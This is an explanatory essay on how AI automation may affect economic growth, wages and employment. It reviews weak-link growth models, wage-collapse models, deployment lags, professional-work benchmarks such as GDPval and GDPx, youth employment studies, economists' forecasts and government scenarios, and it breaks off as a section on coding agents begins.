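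There is fairly good evidence that σ is below 1. If computing could easily replace other inputs, businesses would have spent a growing share of their money on it as it became cheaper. Jones and Tonetti find that the share of income going to computers instead fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even as computing power grew rapidly. Most estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour are between 0.3 and 0.7. Those estimates include the effect of firms automating new tasks in response to prices, so σ itself should be lower.

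### What limited automation was expected to do

When AI takes over a few tasks and does them somewhat more cheaply, weak links hardly matter. The gain in output is roughly the share of costs that AI affects multiplied by the average saving. For example, if AI cut the cost of tasks worth 5% of the economy by 15%, output would rise by about 0.75%.

According to Jones and Tonetti, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. Aghion and Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and estimated 0.7 points a year. Over ten years, the first estimate adds up to less than 1% and the second to about 7%.

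Both estimates are now mainly of historical interest because AI could do far less when they were made. Acemoglu's may still have been right about automation limited to a small set of tasks. It is a poor guide to what happens if AI takes on most office work, because AI would then affect a much larger share of costs and reduce them by much more.

### How much past growth came from automation

Average income in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Electricity, engines, computers and the internet all arrived in that time without changing the long-run rate. Perhaps new technologies don't speed up growth, or perhaps growth would have slowed without them.

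Jones and Tonetti tried to measure how much of the growth came from automation. In their model, either people or machines can do each task, and a firm switches to machines once they become cheaper. They had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each one, decade by decade. By these estimates, machines did about a third of tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. In a typical year, machines took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did.

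They find that switching a task from people to machines does not itself raise productivity, because firms switch when the two cost the same. The gain comes afterwards, because machines keep improving while people improve slowly. In private business as a whole, machines' productivity at their tasks grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's at theirs. In the computer industry, the gap was at least 9.5 points.

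Jones and Tonetti calculated what would have happened if machines had improved as fast as they did but had taken over no new tasks after 1950. At least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity (growth in output that extra labour and capital do not explain) would have disappeared. Better machines would have made already cheap tasks cheaper, while the tasks that people did would have accounted for nearly all costs.

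The broad account is convincing, but the numbers are uncertain. Jones and Tonetti call their use of ChatGPT a "heroic measurement". If the true rate of automation were half ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap between machines and people would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1. The 87% figure also depends on σ, falling to 57% at σ = 0.1 and rising to an implausible 134% at σ = 0.5.

### Two simulations of future growth

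The same model can also simulate the future. Better technology lets machines take over more tasks, which raises output, and part of the extra output funds research that improves technology further. In one simulation, AI continues the historical pattern of private business. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. The figures are from the March 2026 version of the paper.

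| | AI continues past patterns | Every industry improves like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly lead over people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Economic growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Over 6% a year by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above the old trend in 2060 | Infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people |

The infinite income should not be taken literally. The second simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2% a year, more than twice the long-run American average, so its dates are probably too early even if its other assumptions are right.

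Jones and Tonetti tried three endings for each simulation: machines take over every task, people permanently keep 3% of tasks, or the human share shrinks toward zero without reaching it. In the slower simulation, the three paths look the same for about 75 years. Growth figures for the next few decades may therefore be of very little use in predicting whether full automation will eventually happen.

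A rough formula shows why the two simulations differ so much:

Φ ≈ (h + x/(1−σ)) / g

The human improvement rate h is 0.5% a year, the economy's growth rate g is 3%, and the automation rate x is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. When Φ (phi) is above 1 and the human share of tasks shrinks toward zero, each round of growth speeds up the next. With σ = 0.3, Φ is about 1 when x is 1.7% and about 2 when x is 4%.

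The slower simulation is thus very close to the boundary. A more exact calculation gives it a Φ of 0.95, which implies that growth would eventually settle at 19% a year. The economy would approach that rate so slowly that people alive today would see only the beginning of the rise.

The figures have changed with each version, but every version shows a slow start followed by much faster growth. In January, *Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) used σ = 0.5 and projected that income in 2060 would be 19% above trend in the slower case. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), a talk given in May, projected 15% above trend for that case and growth of 13% a year by 2040 for the faster one.

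### Whether AI will reach the weak links sooner

Critics mostly accept that weak links exist but expect AI to remove them much faster. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Jones and Tonetti think people will probably still be rewiring renovated buildings, running kindergarten classes and caring for dementia patients at night for several more decades. Bayesian Investor expects machines to outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires. Weak links such as energy would remain, but the slow improvement of human workers would no longer limit growth.

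Nearly all of this disagreement is about robots. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match a typical person at general labour around 2030, while the slower simulation implies the 2040s or later. The earlier date relies heavily on extrapolating from progress on cognitive tasks to physical tasks, which have been much harder to automate.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) criticises the model for assuming that a single stock of ideas improves every task. Under this assumption, nobody can aim research at the bottlenecks, even though fixing them would bring the highest return. The model also does not separate ideas about AI from other ideas, so it leaves out the feedback within AI research. The paper also suggests adding digital workers to the model, whose numbers could grow as fast as companies invest in them.

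Some of these additions would probably change less than they seem to. Firms have always had a reason to work on their bottlenecks, and past automation rates already reflect that effort. In the model, machines can already replace people at any task, so digital workers would speed up growth only if they could do the tasks that now hold it back.

The objection to the data is stronger, because the records end between 2017 and 2023, before AI could do much general work, and the rate at which machines take over tasks may have changed since then. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) mentions another recent model in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough.

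Jones doesn't rule out an explosion either, but he argues that large gains will come only after machines take over the vast majority of weak links. In the essay with the same title as his talk, he adds that the harms could come sooner than the benefits, because an attacker needs to break only one link in the chain, while producing something valuable requires all of them.

### Why partial automation can raise wages

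In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists than there were then, and they earn more. Jones attributes this to radiologists' other work, which becomes more valuable when software helps with the scans. He thinks automating even 75% of a job's tasks can raise its pay. But a self-driving car does essentially all of an Uber driver's job, so he expects drivers' wages to fall.

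Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, describe how automating one task in a job could let the worker spend more time on the others and raise the value of the remaining bottleneck tasks. They conclude that the usual measures of a job's exposure to AI, which add up the tasks AI can do, will overstate job losses when the tasks depend on each other. Growiec, in *Automation, Partial and Full*, finds that across the whole economy, demand for human work likewise rises while people still do some necessary steps, but declines once machines can do them all.

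These results concern the demand for human work, but pay also depends on how many people can do that work. If thousands of other people could check and sign tax returns, the accountant might have to pass most of the gain on to her clients in lower fees.

### The race between automation and capital

In 2024, the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh built a model of how wages change as AI advances to AGI. They divide human work into small tasks that differ in complexity. Machines can do every task below a certain threshold of complexity, and progress in AI raises the threshold. Whether wages rise or fall depends on how quickly the threshold rises compared with how quickly the economy accumulates capital, meaning the computers and other machines that do the automated work.

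This happens, for example, in a hypothetical economy with one unit of labour and nine of capital, where all tasks are equally important and σ is 0.5. A unit of capital does as much as a unit of labour, but only at tasks that machines can do.

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.2 | 90% |
| 70% | 6.9 | 4.3 | 62% |
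| 80% | 9 | 3.2 | 36% |
| 90% | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| 100% | 10 | 1 | 10% |

At first, automation lets people concentrate on fewer tasks while machines do the rest. Wages rise because human work is scarce compared with machine work. After about 70% of tasks are automated, people crowd into too few remaining tasks, and wages fall even though output is still growing. At 90%, wages have collapsed, and a worker earns no more than a unit of capital does.

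More capital delays the fall in wages. If this economy had 99 units of capital when machines could do 90% of tasks, the wage would be about 30 instead of 1. But once machines can do every task, the wage is 1 no matter how much capital there is, because anyone hiring a worker could use a machine instead.

Korinek and Suh use their model to compare four scenarios.

| Scenario | How automation proceeds | What happens to wages |
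|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over a steady fraction of the remaining tasks each year and never finish | They keep rising |
| AGI in 20 years | Machines can do every task within 20 years | They rise at first, then collapse |
| AGI in 5 years | Machines can do every task within 5 years | They collapse much sooner |
| Burst of automation | Machines quickly take over many tasks, then progress returns to a slow pace | They fall, then recover as capital catches up |

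Output grows in all four scenarios, and it grows fastest when AGI arrives in 5 years. Rapid growth therefore does not guarantee rising wages.

Wages can keep rising in the first scenario because some tasks are always too complex for machines, and there are enough of them to keep people busy. Korinek and Suh describe this as a distribution of task complexity with a thick, endless tail. If the complexity of the tasks people can do has a limit, the tail ends there, and machines can eventually do all of them.

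### Wages after full automation

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, studies the economy after AGI. Unlike most AI researchers, he defines AGI as the ability to do all economically valuable work, including physical work, with a finite amount of computing power. The economy then needs only enough computing power to do all this work, and Restrepo assumes that computing power will grow without limit.

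He divides work into bottleneck work, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, and supplementary work, which can stay at a fixed level without holding growth back. His examples of bottleneck work include producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science. Supplementary work might include the arts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps academic economics.

In this model, computers eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people can still work alongside them. If only people did some kinds, the amount of that work would stay roughly fixed while everything else grew, and its price would rise until using computers for it became worthwhile. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human because it pays too little to justify the computing power.

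If all work is bottleneck work and all workers are alike, output becomes

Y = A · (Q + c·L)

Q is total computing power, L is the number of workers, c is the computing power needed to replace one worker, and A is the output that a unit of computing power produces. Adding a worker raises output as much as adding c units of computing power, so the wage is A·c. In the invented economy's final state, A = 1, Q = 9, c = 1 and L = 1, so output is 10 and the wage is 1.

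This wage does not have to fall whenever computer chips become cheaper to make. A company that replaces a worker with computing power gives up what that power could have produced elsewhere, and A measures that loss. People who do supplementary work earn somewhat less than the computing cost of replacing them, because otherwise companies would automate their jobs too.

Labour's share of income is c·L / (Q + c·L), which tends to zero as computing power grows, though this could take a while. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second and that all the world's computers together could perform about 10^21. On these estimates, eight billion brains have between 80,000 and 8 million times the world's computing power. If computing power doubled every year, it would match them in about 16 to 23 years. The brain estimates are very uncertain, and AI might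 need much more or much less computing than a brain does for the same work.

When AGI also does scientific research, Restrepo finds that technology improves at a rate proportional to the growth of computing power. In his formula, technology multiplies all output, so wages rise as technology improves. If computing power grew by 20% a year and technology by 10%, output would grow by about 30% and wages by about 10%, so workers would become richer every year while their share of income shrank.

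The transition to full automation could be smooth or abrupt. If AI can already do a job but computing power is scarce, companies automate gradually, and total wages rise throughout, though particular skills lose value for a time. If computing power is plentiful and progress is limited by algorithms, each breakthrough can suddenly cut some wages. The last people whose work AI cannot do would earn a large premium until AI could do it too.

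### Objections to Restrepo's model

In *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) praise the model but doubt several of its assumptions. They say computing power may never replace some work, such as professional sport, because audiences care that the athletes are human, but they don't think this would weaken the theory much. The economy could still grow without limit as long as machines could do enough of the other tasks.

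A greater concern is what happens as people grow richer. Restrepo's model has constant returns to scale, so doubling all the work doubles the value people get from it. In reality, richer people spend a larger share of their income on services such as health care and education, and they may eventually want no more of some goods. Some people also value work for its own sake, and full automation would take that away unless they found something to replace it.

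Their other main objection is to taking the growth of computing power for granted. Yearly gains in the performance of ordinary processors fell from 52% around 2000 to 4% between 2015 and 2018, although gains have slowed less for the chips that AI uses. Even when AI can do a job, it can be too expensive to use. They cite a study of jobs that computer vision could already do, which found that people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

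They argued that some abilities might need vastly more computing power, because the best AI score on ARC-AGI-2, a test of working out unfamiliar rules, was 16% despite a huge increase in spending. That evidence is now out of date, as ARC Prize has since reported 95.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra. But their general point still applies to tasks that AI can do but that a person can do for less money.

### Which assumptions make wages collapse

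Restrepo also proves that total wages are at least as high after AGI as before it, which seems to contradict Korinek and Suh. He argues that a group of workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to. In a competitive market, employers outside the zone would have to pay at least that much in total.

Much of the apparent contradiction comes from different starting points. Restrepo compares AGI with an economy that has no computing power at all, while Korinek and Suh's wage collapse starts from the high wages of a partly automated economy. In the invented example, the final wage of 1 is no lower than the wage before automation, but less than a quarter of the peak of 4.3. Thompson and colleagues similarly object that workers might lose in moving from today's partial automation to full automation. That comparison is more relevant to people working now, because machines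 already do most tasks by Jones and Tonetti's count.

Restrepo's guarantee also assumes that labour and computing power are the only scarce inputs. A zone without AGI would still need land and energy, and if demand from data centres raised their prices, people there could not afford their previous standard of living. Korinek and Suh find that a fixed supply of some essential resource can make wages fall further. Restrepo replies that AGI would help expand the supply of energy and even land, and that the combined income from wages and these resources would still rise. Even if it did, a worker who owns no land could be worse off.

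In both models, wages can still grow after full automation if faster technological progress from AI keeps making the whole economy more productive. Trammell and Korinek find that whether wages rise or fall depends on returns to scale, the importance of natural resources and which inputs new technology makes more productive.

Even the favourable cases assume that employers pay workers the full value of what they add. Thompson and colleagues warn that the owners of AI companies could gain enough political power to change this. Wages would matter less to people with another source of income. Restrepo suggests paying a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource and sharing the returns.

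## How capability turns into economic change, and what forecasters expect

Economic models of growth and wages start from the share of tasks that machines do. Before that share can rise, someone has to turn a capable AI model into a product, and organisations have to buy it, trust it and rearrange their work around it. Forecasters disagree about how long this takes and how much the economy changes as a result.

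### Capability, deployment and transformation

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, distinguish three steps. A capability exists once any AI system has it, probably inside the company that built the system. Deployment comes when the capability is part of widely used products or everyday work. Transformation begins when AI has large, measurable effects on things like productivity, jobs or national security.

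An AI researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right, because the researcher is predicting what AI will be able to do and the economist is predicting when it will change the economy. Governments also need to watch both capabilities and economic effects, for different purposes. A model that can plan cyberattacks may be dangerous before many people use it, while policies on jobs and training can respond to effects that appear later.

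RAND cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers to show how far apart the dates for AI capability and full automation can be, though the survey is much too old to serve as a current forecast. The median estimate gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but put the automation of all labour at 2116. RAND says the dates differ because full automation requires deployment as well as capability.

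The 69-year gap is a poor measure of how long deployment takes, though. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should also be able to do every job. RAND's researchers cite the gap as an example of how much a question's wording can change the answer. The dates were also unstable, since a survey one year earlier had produced 2060 and 2164.

History provides better evidence of delay. Productivity across American manufacturing rose only two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity.

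### AI as a "normal technology"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to follow a similar course. They call it a "normal technology", which is easy to misread, because they also expect it to change society as much as the industrial revolution did. By "normal" they mean that its effects will arrive by the same route as those of earlier technologies. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, described that route in four steps, with software as the example:

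1. Methods: researchers build more capable models.
2. Products: companies turn the models into something people can use, such as a coding agent.
3. Early adoption: users find out what the product is good for. Many programmers began by letting a model write whatever it liked, then developed more careful methods for software that customers depend on.
4. Adaptation: organisations and whole industries restructure around the technology.

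Adaptation is the slowest step. Narayanan thinks it takes decades and has barely begun, even in software. He speculates that companies might eventually write their own programs instead of buying them, which would change the software industry's role.

Factory electrification shows why adaptation can take so long. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine that drove every machine through gears and belts. At first, owners only replaced this engine with an electric one, and they gained little. The large gains came about 40 years later, after owners realised that electricity could carry power wherever they needed it. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, but this also required new ways of training and hiring people, and new labour laws. Narayanan expects companies that treat an AI agent as a drop-in replacement for a worker to be similarly disappointed.

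He also thinks businesses may have good reasons to hesitate. His team at Princeton University measured the reliability of models released over about two years. They tested whether an agent produces the same result each time, handles small changes, detects its own failures, and avoids irreversible ones. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Random failures are especially awkward for a company because it can't avoid them by giving an agent only the tasks it always gets right.

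Narayanan concludes that an agent can currently combine only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working without supervision, and handling high-stakes jobs. An aircraft's autopilot does a high-stakes job without supervision, but it isn't general-purpose. A general-purpose agent that drafts contracts still needs a lawyer to check them.

### Whether AI could speed up its own deployment

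People who expect a faster transition can reply that electricity is a bad comparison because software spreads through the internet without anyone having to rebuild a factory. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. More importantly, RAND's researchers point out that sufficiently capable AI might help with its own deployment, which electric motors could not do. An AI agent could map a company's procedures, connect its old databases and write the training manual, which is much of the work that makes adaptation slow.

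AI could change the economy even if existing companies don't adapt, because new ones could replace them. New companies have no established operations to reorganize. In one scenario from the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), start-ups built around AI take business from slower rivals, and the competition pushes other firms to accept the legal risks of using AI.

Narayanan accepts that a future break, perhaps from AI that improves itself, could make his framework fail. But he doubts that any single laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. He expects self-improvement to help most with qualities a computer can check, such as speed, and less with creativity. Many obstacles also lie outside the laboratory. For example, faster thinking does not remove the need to test a new drug on thousands of patients.

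Adoption figures fit either view. The Government Office for Science reports that ChatGPT grew from about 200 million weekly users in mid-2024 to around 800 million in late 2025. Yet by one estimate, generative AI assisted with only about 3% of American working hours in 2024. Millions of people can try a tool within a month without their employers changing how work is organised.

The argument for faster deployment seems strongest for office work in new or small firms, where a few people can change everything at once. I expect four decades is far too long an estimate for that work. The argument is weaker where the delay comes from a law, a physical process or a customer who wants a person to be responsible.

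### Why expert-level scores have had small economic effects

The gap between capability and effect is easiest to see in GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work. *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) describes its 1,320 tasks, which come from 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to American output. Professionals with an average of over 14 years' experience wrote them from real work products such as legal briefs, engineering blueprints and nursing care plans.

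Expert graders then compare the AI's work with a human professional's. In 2025, they judged work by leading AI to be as good or better 47.6% of the time, according to *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026). Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 reached parity with the professionals a few months later, but the economic effects remained muted.

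Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, blames benchmarks' reliance on tidy, self-contained tasks, a limitation that METR's tests share. In early 2026, an Epoch AI writer gave AI agents three tasks from his own job to find out how much this matters.

The first was to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model. The agent's site looked good but gave badly wrong results. The second was to write an article from data he supplied. After two rounds of feedback totaling about 40 comments, he still preferred to start from scratch. The last was to move a finished article from Google Docs to the newsletter platform Substack and Epoch AI's website, which usually took him about two hours. One agent copied the main text to Substack correctly but made up the footnotes.

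Agents have improved a lot since then, and the writer gave each task an even chance of being doable by AI between late 2027 and early 2029. But he argued that he would not lose his job as soon as an agent could do all three, because he would move on to whatever agents still did badly. People tend to discover those bottlenecks only when they reach them.

On 2 November 2026, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, released GDPx, a newer test that tries to include the untidy parts of real work. Unlike GDPval, which supplies all the necessary information in the prompt, GDPx places an agent in a simulated workplace and makes it find what it needs. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* describes a finance exercise in which the agent has to search about 2,000 files on the purchase of a snack company.

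The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 12% of the tasks. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026) gives 10.9% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 9.6% for GPT-6 Astra. Every model scored zero in law, and only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance.

These scores probably understate what AI can do for a business. Safety filters stopped some models from completing work in biology and cybersecurity, and GPT-6 Astra would rank first if the affected fields were excluded. The test also predates GPT-6.2 Astra. Most importantly, a pass rate leaves out the value of a failing draft that still saves a professional half a day. Still, the gap between parity on GDPval and 12% on GDPx suggests that finding the right information is a large part of professional work, and that a test which supplies it leaves out much of the difficulty. IBTimes UK reports that the newer version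 of GDPval also uses longer assignments.

### What employment data show so far

If AI is replacing workers on a large scale, employment should fall first in the jobs most exposed to it. In 2025, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found some evidence of this among Americans aged 22 to 25. Their employment in the most exposed occupations had fallen 13% relative to other work since generative AI became widespread, with little effect on older workers. In an August 2026 update, the researchers estimated that employment of young people in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers, but they still found no widespread displacement.

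It is hard to show that AI caused the decline. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews several studies with mixed evidence. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline among young workers in Denmark, but it was no larger at firms that had adopted generative AI. Davis found that employment in American sectors highly exposed to AI had lagged behind the rest of the economy since late 2022, although wages there had not fallen. Gimbel and colleagues found that the overall mix of occupations had barely changed.

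Later studies from other countries are just as mixed. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (October 2026) reports that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI, with no discernible fall in total employment. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring substantially. Head Topics reported in November 2026 that youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

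AI has probably reduced some entry-level hiring, but nobody can yet separate its effect from that of a generally weak market for young workers. Companies can cut hiring without dismissing anyone, so an effect on new graduates could appear years before one on total employment. The Danish result is the main reason for caution, because if AI were the cause, the firms using it should have cut back more than other firms.

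Company announcements are an even less reliable guide. Narayanan and Kapoor examined layoffs that software companies had attributed to AI, and found that each company was under financial pressure. Job losses also can't be inferred directly from capability. Narayanan says AI translation came close to human quality nearly a decade ago, yet the number of human translators has stayed roughly stable, partly because cheaper translation led people to translate more.

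### What economists and other experts expect

Karger and colleagues asked five groups for forecasts between October 2025 and February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of exceptionally accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours on average. The economists mostly studied AI or economic growth, and only two came from a separate list of very prominent economists. Few of the invited experts took part, so the team weighted the economists' answers by experience and region to make them more representative.

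Respondents considered three scenarios for what AI could do by the end of 2030. AI counted as having an ability only if it was as cheap and reliable as a person.

| Scenario | Examples of what AI can do | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day; unloading dishwashers in some homes | 38.6% |
| Moderate | Almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days; driving anywhere a person can | 47.4% |
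| Rapid | Most cognitive and physical tasks, better than people; years of research in months or days | 14.0% |

Every group considered the rapid scenario the least likely. Models have improved a lot since the survey closed, and the programming example in the slow scenario now looks nearly out of date. A separate panel in February 2026 gave rapid progress a higher probability, though its economic forecasts were much the same.

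The next table gives the economists' median forecasts, first overall and then on the assumption that the rapid scenario comes true.

| Measure for the United States | Recent level | 2030, overall | 2050, overall | 2030, rapid | 2050, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly economic growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 61% | 58.3% | About 59% | 55% |
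| Wealth held by the richest 10% of households | 71.2% | 73.2% | 75% | 75% | 80% |
| Workers' share of national income | 55.5% | 54.3% | 50% | 52% | 45% |
| Working hours assisted by generative AI | About 3% | 10.1% | 40% | 24.2% | 62% |

The economists gave moderate or rapid progress a combined probability of 61%, yet their overall growth forecast is almost the same as the recent rate. They most often attributed this to slow diffusion, meaning that a technology takes a long time to spread from first availability to general use. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade conflicts, and shortages of energy and chips. Their 2.5% forecast is still more optimistic than most official and private forecasts for the late 2020s, which are around 2%.

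AI accounts for only part of the forecast fall in labour-force participation. In the rapid scenario, participation drops seven points from its early 2026 level, to 55% in 2050. In the slow scenario it still drops to 59.2%, mainly because the population is ageing. The 4.2-point difference between the scenarios, applied to about 270 million adults, is roughly 11 million people, which Karger and colleagues round to 10 million lost jobs.

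All these changes have precedents. American economic growth averaged about 4% a year from 1951 to 1973, labor force participation was below 60% before women entered the workforce in large numbers, and the richest tenth last held 80% of wealth in the late 1930s. Economists still expected median household income to rise in the rapid scenario, from about $81,000 in 2023 to $100,000 by 2050, after allowing for inflation. The AI experts expected faster growth, at 5.3% a year by 2050, but every group's median forecast was far below the 30% that some believers in explosive growth predict.

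The medians don't show the wide range of outcomes the economists considered possible. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' full forecasts for 2050 under rapid progress, they found about a one-in-seven chance that participation would be below 45% and a one-in-ten chance that growth would be above 8.4%.

The economists' growth forecast for the rapid scenario seems low to me. After 20 years, an economy growing at 3.5% a year would be only about 21% larger than if it had grown at 2.5%. On the weak-link arithmetic, making half of all tasks nearly free would at least double output once people had moved to the remaining work. AI that costs the same as a person saves nothing at first, but computing costs have been falling fast. The forecast therefore makes most sense if deployment takes decades or if some very large bottlenecks remain. Karger and colleagues suggest that the survey may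 also have pulled respondents toward historical data by displaying it prominently.

### Whether the disagreement is about AI or about economics

Two people can forecast different growth rates because they disagree about how much growth rapid AI progress would bring or about how likely that progress is. Both may give rapid progress a 10% chance, but one may expect it to bring 3% growth and the other 8%. Or both may expect it to bring 8% growth, but one may give it a 5% chance and the other 50%. Cunningham argued in 2025 that most of the public disagreement was about the future pace of AI. Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion.

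The researchers divided the variation in the economists' forecasts into four parts. For growth in 2030, 78.7% came from each economist's own uncertainty about what would happen within a scenario, and 4.9% from their uncertainty about which scenario would occur. Disagreement between economists about the effects of a given level of AI accounted for 16.1%, and disagreement about how likely that level was accounted for only 0.3%. For participation in 2050, the two figures for disagreement were 39.7% and 0.2%.

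Part of this result follows from how the calculation works. Karger and colleagues had only enough detail to separate the rapid scenario from the other two combined, so disagreement about whether progress will be slow or moderate counts as disagreement about effects. Half of the economists also put the probability of rapid progress between about 7% and 20%, which left little room for disagreement about it.

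The rapid scenario also has no upper limit, so one economist might imagine AI slightly better than people while another imagines something close to superintelligence. Their different growth forecasts would again look like a dispute about economics. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this problem but think it is small, because the respondents' written explanations described fairly similar kinds of AI.

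Their finding is convincing for academic economists, who would clearly still disagree about AI's effects even if they all accepted the same forecast for AI. It is less convincing for the wider debate, which includes people whose forecasts are far from the typical economist's. The AI Futures Project, for example, gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Such people must disagree with the typical economist about AI itself as well as its effects.

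### How one level of capability can lead to opposite outcomes for workers

Some governments plan for several possible futures instead of relying on one forecast. Hobbs and colleagues wrote four scenarios for the OECD, using evidence up to October 2025, and the Government Office for Science published five in June 2026. Neither set includes probabilities, but the two are fairly similar.

| What AI can do in 2030 | OECD scenario | UK scenarios |
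|---|---|---|
| About what it could do in late 2025 | Progress Stalls | None |
| Many clearly defined digital tasks, with human guidance | Progress Slows | Slow Burn, Open Frontier |
| Many digital projects that take a person a month | Progress Continues | Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy |
| Virtually all cognitive tasks, at least as well as people | Progress Accelerates | Take-Off |

Hobbs and colleagues considered all four OECD scenarios plausible. Models have since passed the level at which progress stalls in the lowest scenario, so that scenario is now of little use. The OECD scenarios also describe only what AI can do. The UK Government Office for Science adds five other uncertainties in its scenarios, including how widely people use AI and how far it replaces workers instead of helping them, and scores each from 1 to 5.

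| UK scenario | Capability | Adoption | Displacement of workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 4 | 5 |

The Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios have the same capability score. In both, AI can do most of a remote worker's tasks. In Augmented Growth, laws and public expectations keep people involved in most of those tasks, and a shortage of computing power limits how many workers firms can replace. Most firms use AI to produce more instead of cutting staff sharply. Unemployment stays stable, and real wages grow as fast as they did in the 2000s.

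In Transformation Economy, an AI replacement costs much less than a worker, and competition pushes firms to automate whatever people can do remotely. The change begins suddenly in 2029. Unemployment rises to recession levels, and only half of those who lose their jobs find new ones, often at lower pay. Entry-level hiring collapses in many sectors, while experts remain in demand.

The hypothetical accounting firm from earlier could end up with either outcome using the same software, depending on whether cheaper tax returns bring in enough new clients.

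AI can displace more workers even when it is less capable. The Open Frontier scenario has a lower capability score than Augmented Growth but a higher displacement score, because cheap models that anyone can download and modify let firms in technology, finance and professional services replace junior staff. In Slow Burn, AI is about as capable, but firms give it little independence, and job losses stay within a few roles and sectors.

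The two middle scenarios also differ on growth. In Augmented Growth, the British economy could expand by as much as a third over the 2030s, or about 2.9% a year. In Transformation Economy, unemployment and falling wages reduce consumer spending, which cancels almost all of the expected gain, and much of the profit goes to American AI companies. The models of automation and wages leave out this loss of demand, which is one reason output keeps growing in them even when wages collapse.

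These scenarios show that opposite outcomes are possible, but not how likely each one is. The Government Office for Science scored displacement separately from capability, so it could combine the same capability with different results for workers. It also left out any response from the British government, which would surely try to address mass unemployment.

Karger and colleagues found that economists and the public disagree about what that response should be. About 72% of the economists supported retraining for displaced workers, but only 14% supported a guaranteed government job for anyone who wants one, compared with 57% of the public. Retraining suits Augmented Growth well, since many new jobs appear there. It would help much less in Transformation Economy, where half of the displaced workers find no job to retrain for.

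The good outcome, Augmented Growth, may not last. The Government Office for Science warns that the laws, habits and practical limits that protect workers in this outcome could weaken as people get used to AI. Unemployment could then be much higher in the 2030s, even if the technology did not improve further.

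## Software and research

General-purpose models changed software and research early because most of what programmers and theorists produce is digital, and a computer can check much of it. An agent can write a program, run the tests, read the error messages and try again hundreds of times in a night. Automatic checks also make training easier, since developers can reward a model for every program that passes its tests without reading the code. And a programmer can usually start using a new tool the day it comes out, without waiting for regulatory approval or construction.

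### From code completion to agents

GitHub, a Microsoft company that hosts a large share of the world's code, released a preview of its coding assistant Copilot in June 2021, according to Observer's *GitHub COO Kyle Daigle Says the Real A.I. Coding Battle Is About* (2026). Copilot suggested the rest of a line or function as a programmer typed. From late 2022, chat assistants such as ChatGPT could write a whole function on request or explain a bug, but the programmer still had to copy the code into the project, run it and tell the assistant what went wrong.

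Agents do those steps themselves. GitHub released its coding agent in May 2025, and Microsoft tried it on .NET, a set of programming tools that many other programs depend on and that contains millions of lines of code. In ten months the agent proposed 878 changes to the main .NET code, and the engineers accepted 535, or 61%.

The older tools remain in use. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that code completion is still the most widely used Copilot feature. Developers also don't always rely on the tools their companies buy. Observer cites an estimate that 40% of large companies use Copilot, but only 17% of developers use it as their main tool, compared with 28% for Anthropic's Claude Code.

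### METR's two trials with developers

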